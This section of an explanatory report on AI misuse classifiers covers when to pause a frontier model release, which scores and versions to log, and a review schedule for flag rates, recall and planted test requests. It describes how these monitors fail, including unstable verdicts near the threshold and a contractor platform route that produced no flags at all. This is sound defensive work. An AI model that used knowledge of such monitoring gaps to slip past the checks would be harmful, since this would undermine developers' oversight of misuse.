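In November Anthropic chose to delay work on new models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we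 believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Lotz reports that the six-week delay in the headline is a separate measure, which applies to the initial training of the next model and is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment.

During a pause, harmless users go without the better model, and the delay prevents little harm if a rival releases a similar model with a weaker monitor. Before pausing, a company should write down the recall and false-positive rate that would end the pause, because commercial pressure to accept worse performance will grow every week.

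### A review routine

A review is only possible if the company has kept the right records. For each request, it should log the score, the versions of the classifier and the model, the threshold, the product, whether the model answered and what action followed. For each flag, it should also log the reviewer's verdict and the result of any appeal. It should record scores with enough decimal places to tell them apart near the threshold. In Karne's tests, the 1% threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was within 0.00000001 of 1. Between 17% and 25% of requests also got a different verdict from one run to the next.

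How long to keep the text depends on privacy as well as usefulness. Scores and version numbers reveal much less than the text, so a company could keep them longer than the 30 days Anthropic set for Fable 5 conversations. If misuse is discovered after two months, the company could still check how close the request came to the threshold.

The table gives a possible schedule for a service with about 10 million requests a day. The intervals and limits are suggestions, not an industry standard.

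| When | What to check | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, by software | Flag rate, median score and number of very high scores for each product | The flag rate moves by a quarter, or a product records no flags |
| Daily, by software | Planted harmful requests sent through every route to the model | Any of them fails to raise a flag |
| Monthly | 100 new attacks by testers, including softly worded ones | Recall falls by 10 percentage points |
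| Monthly | Labels for about 2,000 requests close to the threshold | The harmful share is below half or above twice the target |
| Quarterly | The estimates of π and R | Their product has changed by more than a factor of two |
| Immediately | A more capable model, a new tool, a strong open-weight release, a change in the law or a report of a bypass | The event itself |

The limit on the flag rate should depend on the size of the change, not on its statistical significance. With 10,000 flags a day, chance alone moves the count by about 1%, so a significance test would trigger alerts for changes too small to matter. Labels are much scarcer. With R at 100, about 20 of the 2,000 requests near the threshold should be harmful, which is enough to detect a doubling of that number but not a 25% rise.

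The checks on every route take little work and might have caught the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day. The platforms carried around 400,000 exchanges a day, so at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers measured on ordinary traffic, the classifiers should have raised about 200 flags daily. The records contained none. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, so the list of routes needs checking too.

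Scheduled reviews are too slow for some events. According to Anthropic, the US government imposed its export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out. Someone must have the authority to change a threshold or restrict a model within hours, and should record the values of π and R behind the change.
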